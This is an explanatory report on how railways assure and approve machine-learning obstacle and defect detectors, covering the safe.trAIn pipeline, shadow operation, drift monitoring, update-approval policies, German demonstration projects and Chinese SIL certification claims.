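Railways usually update safety-critical software at intervals of months or years because reassessment takes so long. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) expect learned components to need continual updates because of anomalies found in service, changes in operating conditions, and new legal requirements such as additional mandatory tests.

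The safe.trAIn project therefore designed a pipeline, a largely automated sequence of development and safety checks. Its basic rule is that any change to the model or the data must go through the entire assurance process immediately, according to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report from Siemens Mobility by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß.

| Stage | What software can do | What people must do |
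|---|---|---|
| 1. ODD and hazards | Keep the system model and safety analyses consistent | Decide whether the change creates new hazards |
| 2. Data | Measure the quality of images and labels | Interpret results such as three-dimensional histograms |
| 3. Training and model checks | Train the network; measure its performance and robustness | Interpret heat maps; choose acceptable limits |
| 4. Virtual tests | Run the system on real and synthetic recordings | Choose scenarios that represent service |
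| 5. Hardware and field tests | Repeat tests on the target hardware; record data on the train | Plan the runs and judge the results |
| 6. Safety case | Update test reports and the arguments that use them | Review the development process; interpret the evidence |
| 7. Independent assessment | Supply the documents | Judge whether the evidence is sufficient |
| 8. Service | Monitor the system and collect unfamiliar situations | Decide whether to retrain |

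In the fourth stage, a program loads the test data and the model from a shared store, runs the system and calculates the scores. It sends the scores to a safety-case tool, which can compare them with thresholds. The project used this process to generate validation reports automatically for two learned detectors. Meller and colleagues say the project also showed that the safety analyses and test results could be kept consistent when the model changed.

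People still have to produce some of the evidence. Zeller and Schnitzer note that a pipeline can generate part of the documentation for a review but cannot carry out the review. People also have to choose the acceptance criteria and thresholds, and Röhrig found the project's choices unconvincing in places.

Engel and Ortmeier (2025), in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, describe a related platform that produces reproducible, digitally signed evaluation reports. A signature protects a report from later alteration, which is useful when there are dozens of releases, but it does not make the test data more representative.

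The pipeline is also a collection of support tools. If the scoring program overlooks a certain kind of miss, it will do so for every release. The project did not examine how to qualify its tools. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, a summary by another of the project's assessors, describes tool qualification as more important for machine learning than for conventional development, because tool errors that cause faults in the product are harder to discover.

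The independent assessor enters at the seventh stage, after the supplier has completed the safety case and before the new release controls trains in regular service. Zeller and colleagues left open how to deliver the necessary documents at the end of each short development cycle and how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. The TÜV organisations later found the general approach plausible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. They assessed a concept, so their findings provide little evidence of how quickly an assessor could approve an update.

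The speed of assessment may determine how useful the automation is. If the tests take one night and the assessment takes three months, the railway can have at most about four updates a year. Röhrig and TÜV NORD both found that assessing learned components depends less on checking conformity with rules and more on expert judgement of each case, which is hard to speed up.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a new release processes live images on a train in service while the approved release, or a driver, remains in control. Zeller and colleagues propose beginning field tests this way and letting the new release control the train only after it has passed. Both releases receive the same images, so the supplier can compare their outputs. CENELEC requires the supplier to ensure that two versions of a component on the same system cause no harm. This is easiest if the new release has its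 own computer.

Shadow operation is good at measuring false alarms, because trains spend most of their time on empty track. Ten trains that each run 5,000 hours a year together run about 4,200 hours a month. If the new release would have caused no unnecessary stops in that time, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that it would cause fewer than one per about 1,400 hours on average.

It provides far less evidence about missed people. On the example line, ten trains would have about ten encounters a year with people on the track, and five of those would depend on the detector. Collecting 299 encounters that depend on the detector would take 60 years with ten trains, or about seven months with 1,000. If 1% of the people on the track are lying down, the ten trains would meet one of them about once in ten years.

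Comparing two releases also shows only where they disagree. In the earlier example, the old release missed 20 people and the new one missed 12, including seven whom both missed. The comparison would show the 18 people whom only one release missed, but not those seven. The supplier would learn that the new release was better, but would need a driver's report, another sensor or staged encounters to find out how good it was.

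If the new release would have braked earlier, the recorded images also do not show what would have happened next, because the train that recorded them did not brake at that point.

### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in the mix of inputs, while the correct answer for any particular image stays the same. The first snow of winter, new station lamps and a camera lens that slowly yellows all cause it.

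Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. Suppose a railway allows trains to pass workers who stand at least two metres from the rail, and then increases the distance to 2.5 metres. The correct label for an image of a worker at 2.2 metres changes from "no obstacle" to "obstacle". The safe.trAIn project overlooked such changes when it dismissed concept drift as irrelevant. A railway knows when it changes its rules, so it can put each change through the procedure for software changes before the new rule takes effect.

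Data drift can make a frozen detector less safe. For example, the detector described earlier, which performs poorly at dusk, would stop meeting its 1% target if encounters at dusk became twice as common.

The surroundings can also change the target. If a new housing estate doubles the number of encounters that depend on the detector, the example line's target tightens from 1% to 0.5%. A detector that fails in 0.8% of encounters would then miss the target, even though it works as well as before.

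### How soon a monitor can notice

Monitoring for data drift has to detect both changes in the inputs and a significant decline in performance. It is one of the gaps that safe.trAIn left open. Drift monitors detect trends, unlike the monitors that act within a single encounter. Some drift monitors work much faster than others.

A monitor can detect changes in the inputs quickly. Suppose that 10% of a fleet's journeys normally produce low-contrast images, and that the fleet makes 100 independent journeys a day. Chance typically moves the daily share by about three percentage points, so a jump to 20% would stand out within a day or two. Real journeys are not independent, because one foggy morning affects many trains at once. The monitor would therefore need records from at least a full year to distinguish an unusual change from ordinary weather.

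Such an alarm shows that the images have changed, not that the detector has become worse. Meller and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell unfamiliar objects that matter from unfamiliar background.

A decline in performance takes much longer to confirm. On the example line, 1,000 trains have about 500 encounters a year that depend on the detector. With a failure rate of 1%, they would miss about five people a year, and if the rate doubled they would miss about ten. If the railway raised an alarm after ten misses in a year, it would have only a 54% chance of noticing the doubled rate in the first year, and a 3% chance of a false alarm in a year when the rate was still 1%. Every miss in this example is fatal, so ten people would have died before the alarm was raised. With ten trains and a 1% failure rate, the railway would expect one miss in 20 years.

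Railways therefore need faster, indirect measurements. The map check described earlier provides one. If the detector starts to report masts later than usual, the camera may be dirty or failing. A supplier could also repeat some staged encounters each season.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposed framework for supervising autonomous robots, recommends different responses to sudden and gradual changes. A system that suddenly leaves its ODD should go to a safe state at once. If its surroundings drift away from those in which it was certified, it should be recertified or have its ODD revised, even if the model has not changed.

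They would not restrict the system for gradual drift alone. That seems too lenient for a train, which could continue at full speed for months on evidence that no longer applies. CENELEC requires measures proportionate to the risk while a supplier investigates a reported problem, and a temporary speed limit would be an obvious choice.

### Freeze, approve each update, or approve a range

**Freezing the model** for years lets evidence accumulate. On the example line, 1,000 trains would add about 500 relevant encounters a year to the record of a single release, but retraining would restart the count. The railway can also respond to a known weakness without changing the network, by lowering speeds or building fences. The model's surroundings can still change, so the railway still has to watch for data drift.

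**Approving each update** fits EN 50716 best. Röhrig supports a similar approach in a 2025 report, expecting safety arguments for learned components to remain specific to each case. The main argument for this policy is that retraining can introduce an error anywhere, so someone independent should look for it. The drawback is that people remain exposed to known faults during the assessment.

Whether an assessment is worth the delay can depend on how often updates are bad. For example, the same 1,000 trains run 5 million hours a year, so a detector that fails in 1% of encounters leads to five deaths a year. Suppose a good update halves the failure rate and a bad one raises it to 3%. Suppose also that an assessment takes six months and catches every bad update, and that without it a bad update would stay in service for a year. Skipping the assessment would prevent 1.25 deaths if the update was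 good and cause ten more if it was bad, so skipping it would be worthwhile only if fewer than one update in nine was bad.

**Approving a bounded range of updates in advance** could allow much faster corrections. The assessor would examine the retraining procedure, its tests and its limits once, and the supplier could then release any update that stayed within those limits. Eide and Holt propose such a range for systems that change often, and compare it to the predetermined change control plans of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

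Road regulation has also begun to cover manufacturers' processes as well as their vehicles. SafeTRANS, a German transport-safety network, cites a new United Nations regulation on automated driving, numbered as a 2026 document, that sets requirements for both. SafeTRANS also observes that continuous development makes a safety case harder to build because there is no fixed end product. However, regulating processes does not necessarily mean that updates no longer need individual approval. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* still describes continuous assessment with data from real operation as a future approach.

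Clauses 6.6 and 9.2 of EN 50716 contain no procedure for approving changes in advance. For a function with a SIL, the assessor has to evaluate the supplier's classification of every change as major or minor. An agreed plan could speed up this evaluation but not remove the need for it.

Defining the range is harder. A limit on how far the parameters may move does not limit what the network might miss, so the plan has to rely on test results. But repeated testing eventually lets a bad release through. If a supplier ran the 299-encounter test on ten releases that each fail in exactly 1% of encounters, with new encounters each time, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Reusing the same encounters would be worse, because the developers could gradually fit the network to them. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new encounters each time. It should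 also follow Eide and Holt's rule that every confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test for later releases.

A few changes have a bounded effect. If the detector reports an obstacle whenever its score exceeds 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.4 cannot make it miss an image that it previously reported. It can only add reports. Some of these will be false alarms, which the supplier can measure in shadow operation. Adding a second detector that can apply the brakes but never release them has a similar effect. Railways could start by approving changes like these in advance, while assessors continue to examine each retrained network. After enough updates, the railways could compare the planned tests with the full assessments to see whether the tests alone would have caught the bad releases.

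## What have railways built and assured so far?

By September 2026, a Siemens train had driven itself from a siding to a platform at a German test centre, checking for obstacles on the way. A demonstration like this shows that equipment can do a job under the conditions in which it was demonstrated. A research safety case, such as safe.trAIn's, sets out how a supplier could argue that a system is safe, but does not authorise its use. Only an approval allows a railway to rely on the system in service. Announcements often do not distinguish clearly between the three, and many leave unclear whether safety depends on a learned component.

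### Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot

The robot that photographs the undersides of trains is part of Deutsche Bahn's ARGO project, which has funding from Europe's Rail. Qualified staff currently inspect high-speed trains by eye before the trains exceed a set distance. Walter and Hegemann describe a prototype with five cameras, one of them on a movable arm, that staff steered from a tablet. In 2024 the supplier was still developing a version that would make inspection trips automatically.

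Analysing the photographs is harder than taking them. Nearly all of them show healthy parts, so Deutsche Bahn could not realistically collect and label enough examples of damage. One solution is anomaly detection. A network converts photographs of healthy parts into numerical features, and the system scores each new photograph by how far its features lie from those of healthy parts. A torn electrical connection, for example, receives a high score. The method does not need a photograph of every possible defect, but it can miss a crack that hardly changes the features.

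The robot works in a depot and is neither signalling equipment nor part of a train, so EN 50716 does not strictly cover it. Deutsche Bahn's safety department considered a machinery standard, EN ISO 13849-1, but found its requirements not specific enough for such a complex project. It chose EN 50716 because the robot acts like a sensor on the train that takes a reading at fixed distances. This reasoning is sound, because a missed crack leaves the same broken part on the train whether the robot or a permanently fitted sensor missed it. If the robot misses a crack, the train may run until its next inspection before anyone has another chance to find it.

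By choosing EN 50716, the department also committed the supplier to an independent assessor and to methods that depend on the SIL. Walter and Hegemann do not state which SIL applies.

The project team identified hazards with experts from inside and outside the railway, and sorted those related to AI into 12 groups of requirements:

- **Development:** the software lifecycle, model development and testing
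- **Data:** dataset quality, synthetic data, image coverage, image quality and labelling
- **Use:** information overflow, the shadow experiment, the deployment strategy and monitoring

Each group has its own safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The lowest elements of each argument are measures that must be in place before the robot goes into operation. They include records that allow others to reproduce a result, a procedure for managing changes, and instructions that help users oversee the system. The team also adopted the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although nobody had settled whether ARGO was one. Deutsche Bahn has published only excerpts, so outsiders can't check whether the arguments are complete.

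### Counting the robot's misses

Deutsche Bahn plans to test whether the robot is at least as good as an inspector, as the GAME principle requires. In a shadow experiment, both would inspect the same trains over a fixed period, and the project would compare how often each missed a defect.

Walter and Hegemann leave open how to count the misses. One view is that the robot can make up for a defect it misses by finding another that the inspector missed. A stricter view allows this only between functions with the same SIL. An invented result for 100 defects shows why the choice matters:

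| Type of defect | Only the inspector missed it | Only the robot missed it | Both missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks in the bogies | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Loose covers | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The robot missed fewer defects than the inspector overall (eight versus ten) but more cracks (five versus two). If cracks have a higher SIL than loose covers, the robot fails under the stricter rule.

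The stricter rule seems right, because finding six loose covers does not make up for missing a cracked bogie. But it leaves very few cases to compare. The robot and the inspector disagreed on only five cracks, and if they were equally good, at least four of the five would go against the robot by chance about 19% of the time. The overall result is no stronger, since the robot would do at least this well by chance about 39% of the time.

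Real damage is scarce, so the experiment could run for a long time without a conclusive result. Walter and Hegemann mention deliberately damaging parts to create images. Planting such parts on the trains would supply more cases and reveal defects that both sides miss. The inspectors should not know which trains have the planted parts, or they may look harder than usual.

The robot could instead work alongside the inspector. Based on the same figures, only three defects would escape both, as long as the inspector kept looking as carefully as before.

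### Driverless shunting at 40 km/h

In the AutomatedTrain project, which ran from July 2023 to September 2026, DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, and eight partners developed trains that prepare themselves, drive from a siding to their first station, and later park themselves. According to *AutomatedTrain* (2025), by Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the partners limited the project to trains that carry no passengers, travel at up to 40 km/h and do not use level crossings. The trains run under full supervision by the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sets how far each train may go and brakes it if it exceeds its limits.

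These restrictions remove a large part of the safety argument:

| Restriction | Effect on the safety argument |
|---|---|
| Speed of up to 40 km/h | The train stops in about 110 metres, compared with 860 at 120 km/h |
| No passengers | Sudden braking cannot throw passengers to the floor, and nobody is stranded on board |
| Full ETCS supervision | The detector does not have to prevent collisions with other trains |
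| No level crossings | The detector does not have to deal with road traffic crossing the line |
| Same reaction to every object on the track | Nobody has to show that the system can tell a child from a branch |
| Control centre decides what happens after a stop | The system does not have to decide when it is safe to restart |

The shorter stopping distance helps the most, because a crouching person 860 metres away would be only five pixels tall in an image from the camera described earlier. But the main hazard remains, because a train at 40 km/h can still kill someone walking through the yard.

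The partners also simplified the safety argument by not relying on AI. In December 2025, Digitale Schiene Deutschland said there were no plans to use AI or machine learning in safety-relevant functions under current standards. The detector therefore does not classify objects, and it uses a digital map to help avoid false alarms. Approval of this system would be valuable to railways, but it would not set a precedent for using a trained network in a safety function.

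The project does use AI as a support tool. The software company Codewerk developed an AI test-case generator, which is a T2 tool, aiming to more than halve the testing effort. A test engineer then adapts the generated test cases.

Siemens also led safe.trAIn, whose partners made the opposite assumption. According to a safe.trAIn presentation (2025), only machine learning can currently perform obstacle detection. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different tasks. Conventional software may be enough to stop for any solid object 110 metres ahead in a yard, but a regional train has to detect obstacles much further ahead and cannot stop for every bush.

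### What the partners showed in 2026

The partners presented their results at InnoTrans, the railway trade fair held in Berlin in September. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the handbook for the fair, describes two trains with nearly identical hardware but different software:

- **A Siemens Mireo** drove without a driver from the stabling area to the first platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre. During the fair it ran on the Havelland railway, which had a test field for it.
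- **A Class 430 train from the Stuttgart S-Bahn** carried a detector made by Bosch in shadow mode.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) states that the Class 430 has no authorisation for driverless running on the national network. A qualified driver drove all its test runs there. The conversion did not affect the train's existing authorisation, which makes shadow operation an easy way to gather data but also means that the authorisation is not evidence about the detector.

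The project tested the complete system at Siemens' own test centre, but some reports made the result sound more advanced. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* says the project demonstrated driverless operation "on an open rail network".

TÜV Süd, the independent assessor, examined the project's architecture and requirements specification. These belong to the first five phases of the EN 50126 lifecycle, which run from the initial concept to the division of requirements among subsystems. Detailed design, validation and acceptance come later, so the assessment is stronger evidence for the system's plan than for the trains at the fair.

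None of the partners' accounts reports an approval for driverless service. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* says the project laid groundwork for standardisation and "subsequent approval".

The next project, RemODtrAIn, returns to learned detection. According to Siemens' *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations*, 12 partners will combine AI-supported detection with remote control of trains in depots. They plan to test the detector in daily operation on the Berlin S-Bahn. RailMarket's *Siemens Mobility* reports that Siemens has already had a detector recording in the background there. Vehicle testing and validation are expected in 2028. A remote operator may help when the system is unsure, but can't react to a person whom neither the detector nor the video reveals.

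### Which trains could be certified?

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022), Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska designed, on paper, a train with learned components and evaluated it against ANSI/UL 4600 to see whether it could be certified. They concluded that freight trains, metros and trams of this design could be certified, but high-speed passenger trains could not.

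Their design leaves all braking decisions to a conventional controller, which engineers can certify under existing railway standards. Learned components only supply it with information, and each one has a conventional partner. For obstacle detection, it works like this:

1. Two channels, each with its own sensors, look for obstacles. One uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network.
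2. A conventional voting program compares their answers. If both report an obstacle but disagree about the distance, it passes on the shorter distance.
3. If one channel keeps reporting an obstacle while the other reports clear track, the voting program declares a failure.
4. The train makes an emergency stop and then continues in a restricted mode, for instance at lower speed.

Haxthausen and colleagues argue that the two channels fail independently because they work so differently, so engineers can multiply their failure probabilities. They require that neither channel have systematic errors, a condition a frozen network can hardly meet. The train also loses braking distance while the voting program waits in case a disagreement resolves itself.

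Two omissions limit the conclusion further. The paper does not calculate the remaining risk. It also leaves out the function that replaces a driver's sense of the train's condition (a driver may hear a rail break, for example), because nobody knows how to specify it. The paper's term "certifiable" therefore applies to most of an autonomous train and assumes that someone can solve the rest.

They were more sceptical about trains that rely on learned perception alone, which they considered neither certifiable nor advisable. Railways have far fewer images than the car industry, so railway estimates of failure rates are less trustworthy.

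The 120 km/h boundary comes from a 2021 review of research on railway obstacle detection. It was the highest speed for which the review reported experimental evidence, so later experiments could raise it. But a successful run at 120 km/h does not establish that the detector can find a person 860 metres away. Detection is much harder at higher speeds. Under the same braking assumptions, a train at 200 km/h needs about 2.3 kilometres to stop, and a crouching person at that distance would be two pixels tall in the camera described earlier.

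### What has changed since 2022

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska worked on the missing calculation in 2023. They built up their obstacle detector for freight trains in five steps, from single channels to three two-channel modules and a voter, and concluded that a railway could place high confidence in it despite realistic uncertainties in the detector's neural network. However, their model treats the three modules as independent, so it leaves out conditions that would make all three fail at once.

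The standards have changed less than the mathematics. According to a source cited in the 2022 analysis, railway standards forbade AI above SIL 1. EN 50716 has since replaced the software standard of that time and contains no such ban. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, a 2026 survey, reports that deep learning in railways still has no standardised route to certification.

CLEARSY, the French company where Lecomte worked in 2022, now favours a doer-checker design. In its *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), a learned model proposes that the track is free. An independent controller then checks the proposal against rules about the track's geometry, such as gauge and curvature, so safety depends only on the controller.

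Obstacle detection therefore depends heavily on the rules. Standard-gauge rails are 1.435 metres apart, so a person half a metre wide crouching midway between them would hide neither rail from a camera at the front of the train. Rules that check only the shape of the rails could accept that track as clear.

### Claims from China

The boldest claims about learned obstacle detection concern Chinese metros. *Deep Learning-Based Train Obstacle Detection Technology* (2025), from Beijing Jiaotong University, reports that some operators there have already deployed it. The article also describes tests of Intelligent Train Eye, a system that combines cameras, lidar, radar and deep learning.

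Intelligent Train Eye is meant for use when the signalling fails. Protection then drops from SIL 4 to none, and trains have to stop or run below 25 km/h. According to the article, the system provides SIL 2 protection and improves recovery from faults by 30–50%. It passed most of its test cases, which is far from enough to establish SIL 2. The argument for such a fallback is reasonable, because it only has to improve on a driver working without signalling. But a railway that uses it to run trains faster gives up some of the safety that the low speed provided.

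TIDS, an AI-based system from the Chinese company TCT, helps drivers judge the distance to the train ahead when the signalling has failed. It obtained a SIL 2 certificate in 2019 and a SIL 4 certificate in 2021, according to a supplier's description in Railway Technology, *TIDS (Intelligent Obstacle Detection System)*.

The supplier's text leaves out who issued the SIL 4 certificate and exactly what it covers. If it covers a trained network that detects obstacles, it contradicts Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who wrote in September 2026 that railways do not currently use AI for this purpose at the higher SILs. It might instead cover only the computer and its conventional software, or a narrower function such as detecting another train.

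A Chinese draft standard gives some reason for caution. *城市轨道交通列车运行安全障碍物主动检测需求规范* (2024), by the China Communications and Transportation Association (中国交通运输协会), sets three grades for obstacle detection on urban railways:

| Grade | Who or what receives the warning | SIL | Permitted misses | Permitted false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-1 | Driver | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GD-2 | Driver and station controller | 2 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
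| GD-3 | As for GD-2, and the train's protection system | 4 | None | 0.01% |

The drafters describe GD-3 as a hope for future technology, though TCT says it obtained its SIL 4 certificate three years earlier. They consider the two lower grades suitable only for assisting people. By their account, a metro train at 160 km/h needs about 800 metres for an emergency stop, far more than on-board sensors can cover on a line with bends and tunnels. They expect trackside sensors to help.

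The draft's tests could not establish these miss rates, and no test of any length can establish a rate of zero. The moving tests produce 14,400 samples, but these come from only 288 five-second runs, sampled every tenth of a second. If every sample were independent, a detector that missed nothing in these tests would seem to have a miss rate below about 0.02%. Counting each run as one sample raises that limit to about 1%, ten times what GD-1 permits.

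The smallest person among the obstacles listed in the draft is 1.5 metres tall, so a detector could pass without being tested on anyone crouching or lying down.

Another Chinese system, an on-board obstacle detector developed by the Ningbo metro and the signalling company CASCO, can brake the train by itself. *列车车载轨行区障碍物主动检测系统及其应用研究* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of how far away the detector could recognise different obstacles on straight track. The paper's summary gives no SIL, and such tests do not amount to an approval.

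### Has anyone approved a learned component?

An obstacle detector can obtain SIL 4 approval if its task is narrow enough. Railway-News' *GCF's Radar-Based Level Crossing Protection System Clears Italy's Toughest Safety Test* reports that the Italian infrastructure manager RFI has approved one for level crossings. The detector uses radar to watch a fixed area while the barriers are closed. The report mentions no learned component.

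| System | Role of learning in the safety function | Integrity stated | Assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe.trAIn | Detects obstacles | Target of 1% misses per encounter | TÜV organisations, concept only | Research safety case |
| ARGO | Finds defects | No SIL stated | None reported | Prototype |
| AutomatedTrain | None planned | No SIL stated | TÜV Süd, architecture and requirements | Demonstration |
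| Intelligent Train Eye | Detects obstacles | SIL 2 | Certifier not identified | Tested for metro use |
| TIDS | Unclear | SIL 2, later SIL 4 | Certifier not identified | Supplier reports certificates |
| Italian level-crossing radar | None mentioned | SIL 4 | RFI | Approved |

None of the German projects reports an approval for a learned component at SIL 1 or above. This does not establish that there are none worldwide, because the Chinese claims may be counterexamples and the German evidence does not show what has happened in Britain, Japan or elsewhere.

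TCT could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its SIL 4 certificate with the assessor's report. The useful details would be whether the certified function includes the trained network, what happens when the network misses an obstacle, and how the assessor judged the network's failure rate.
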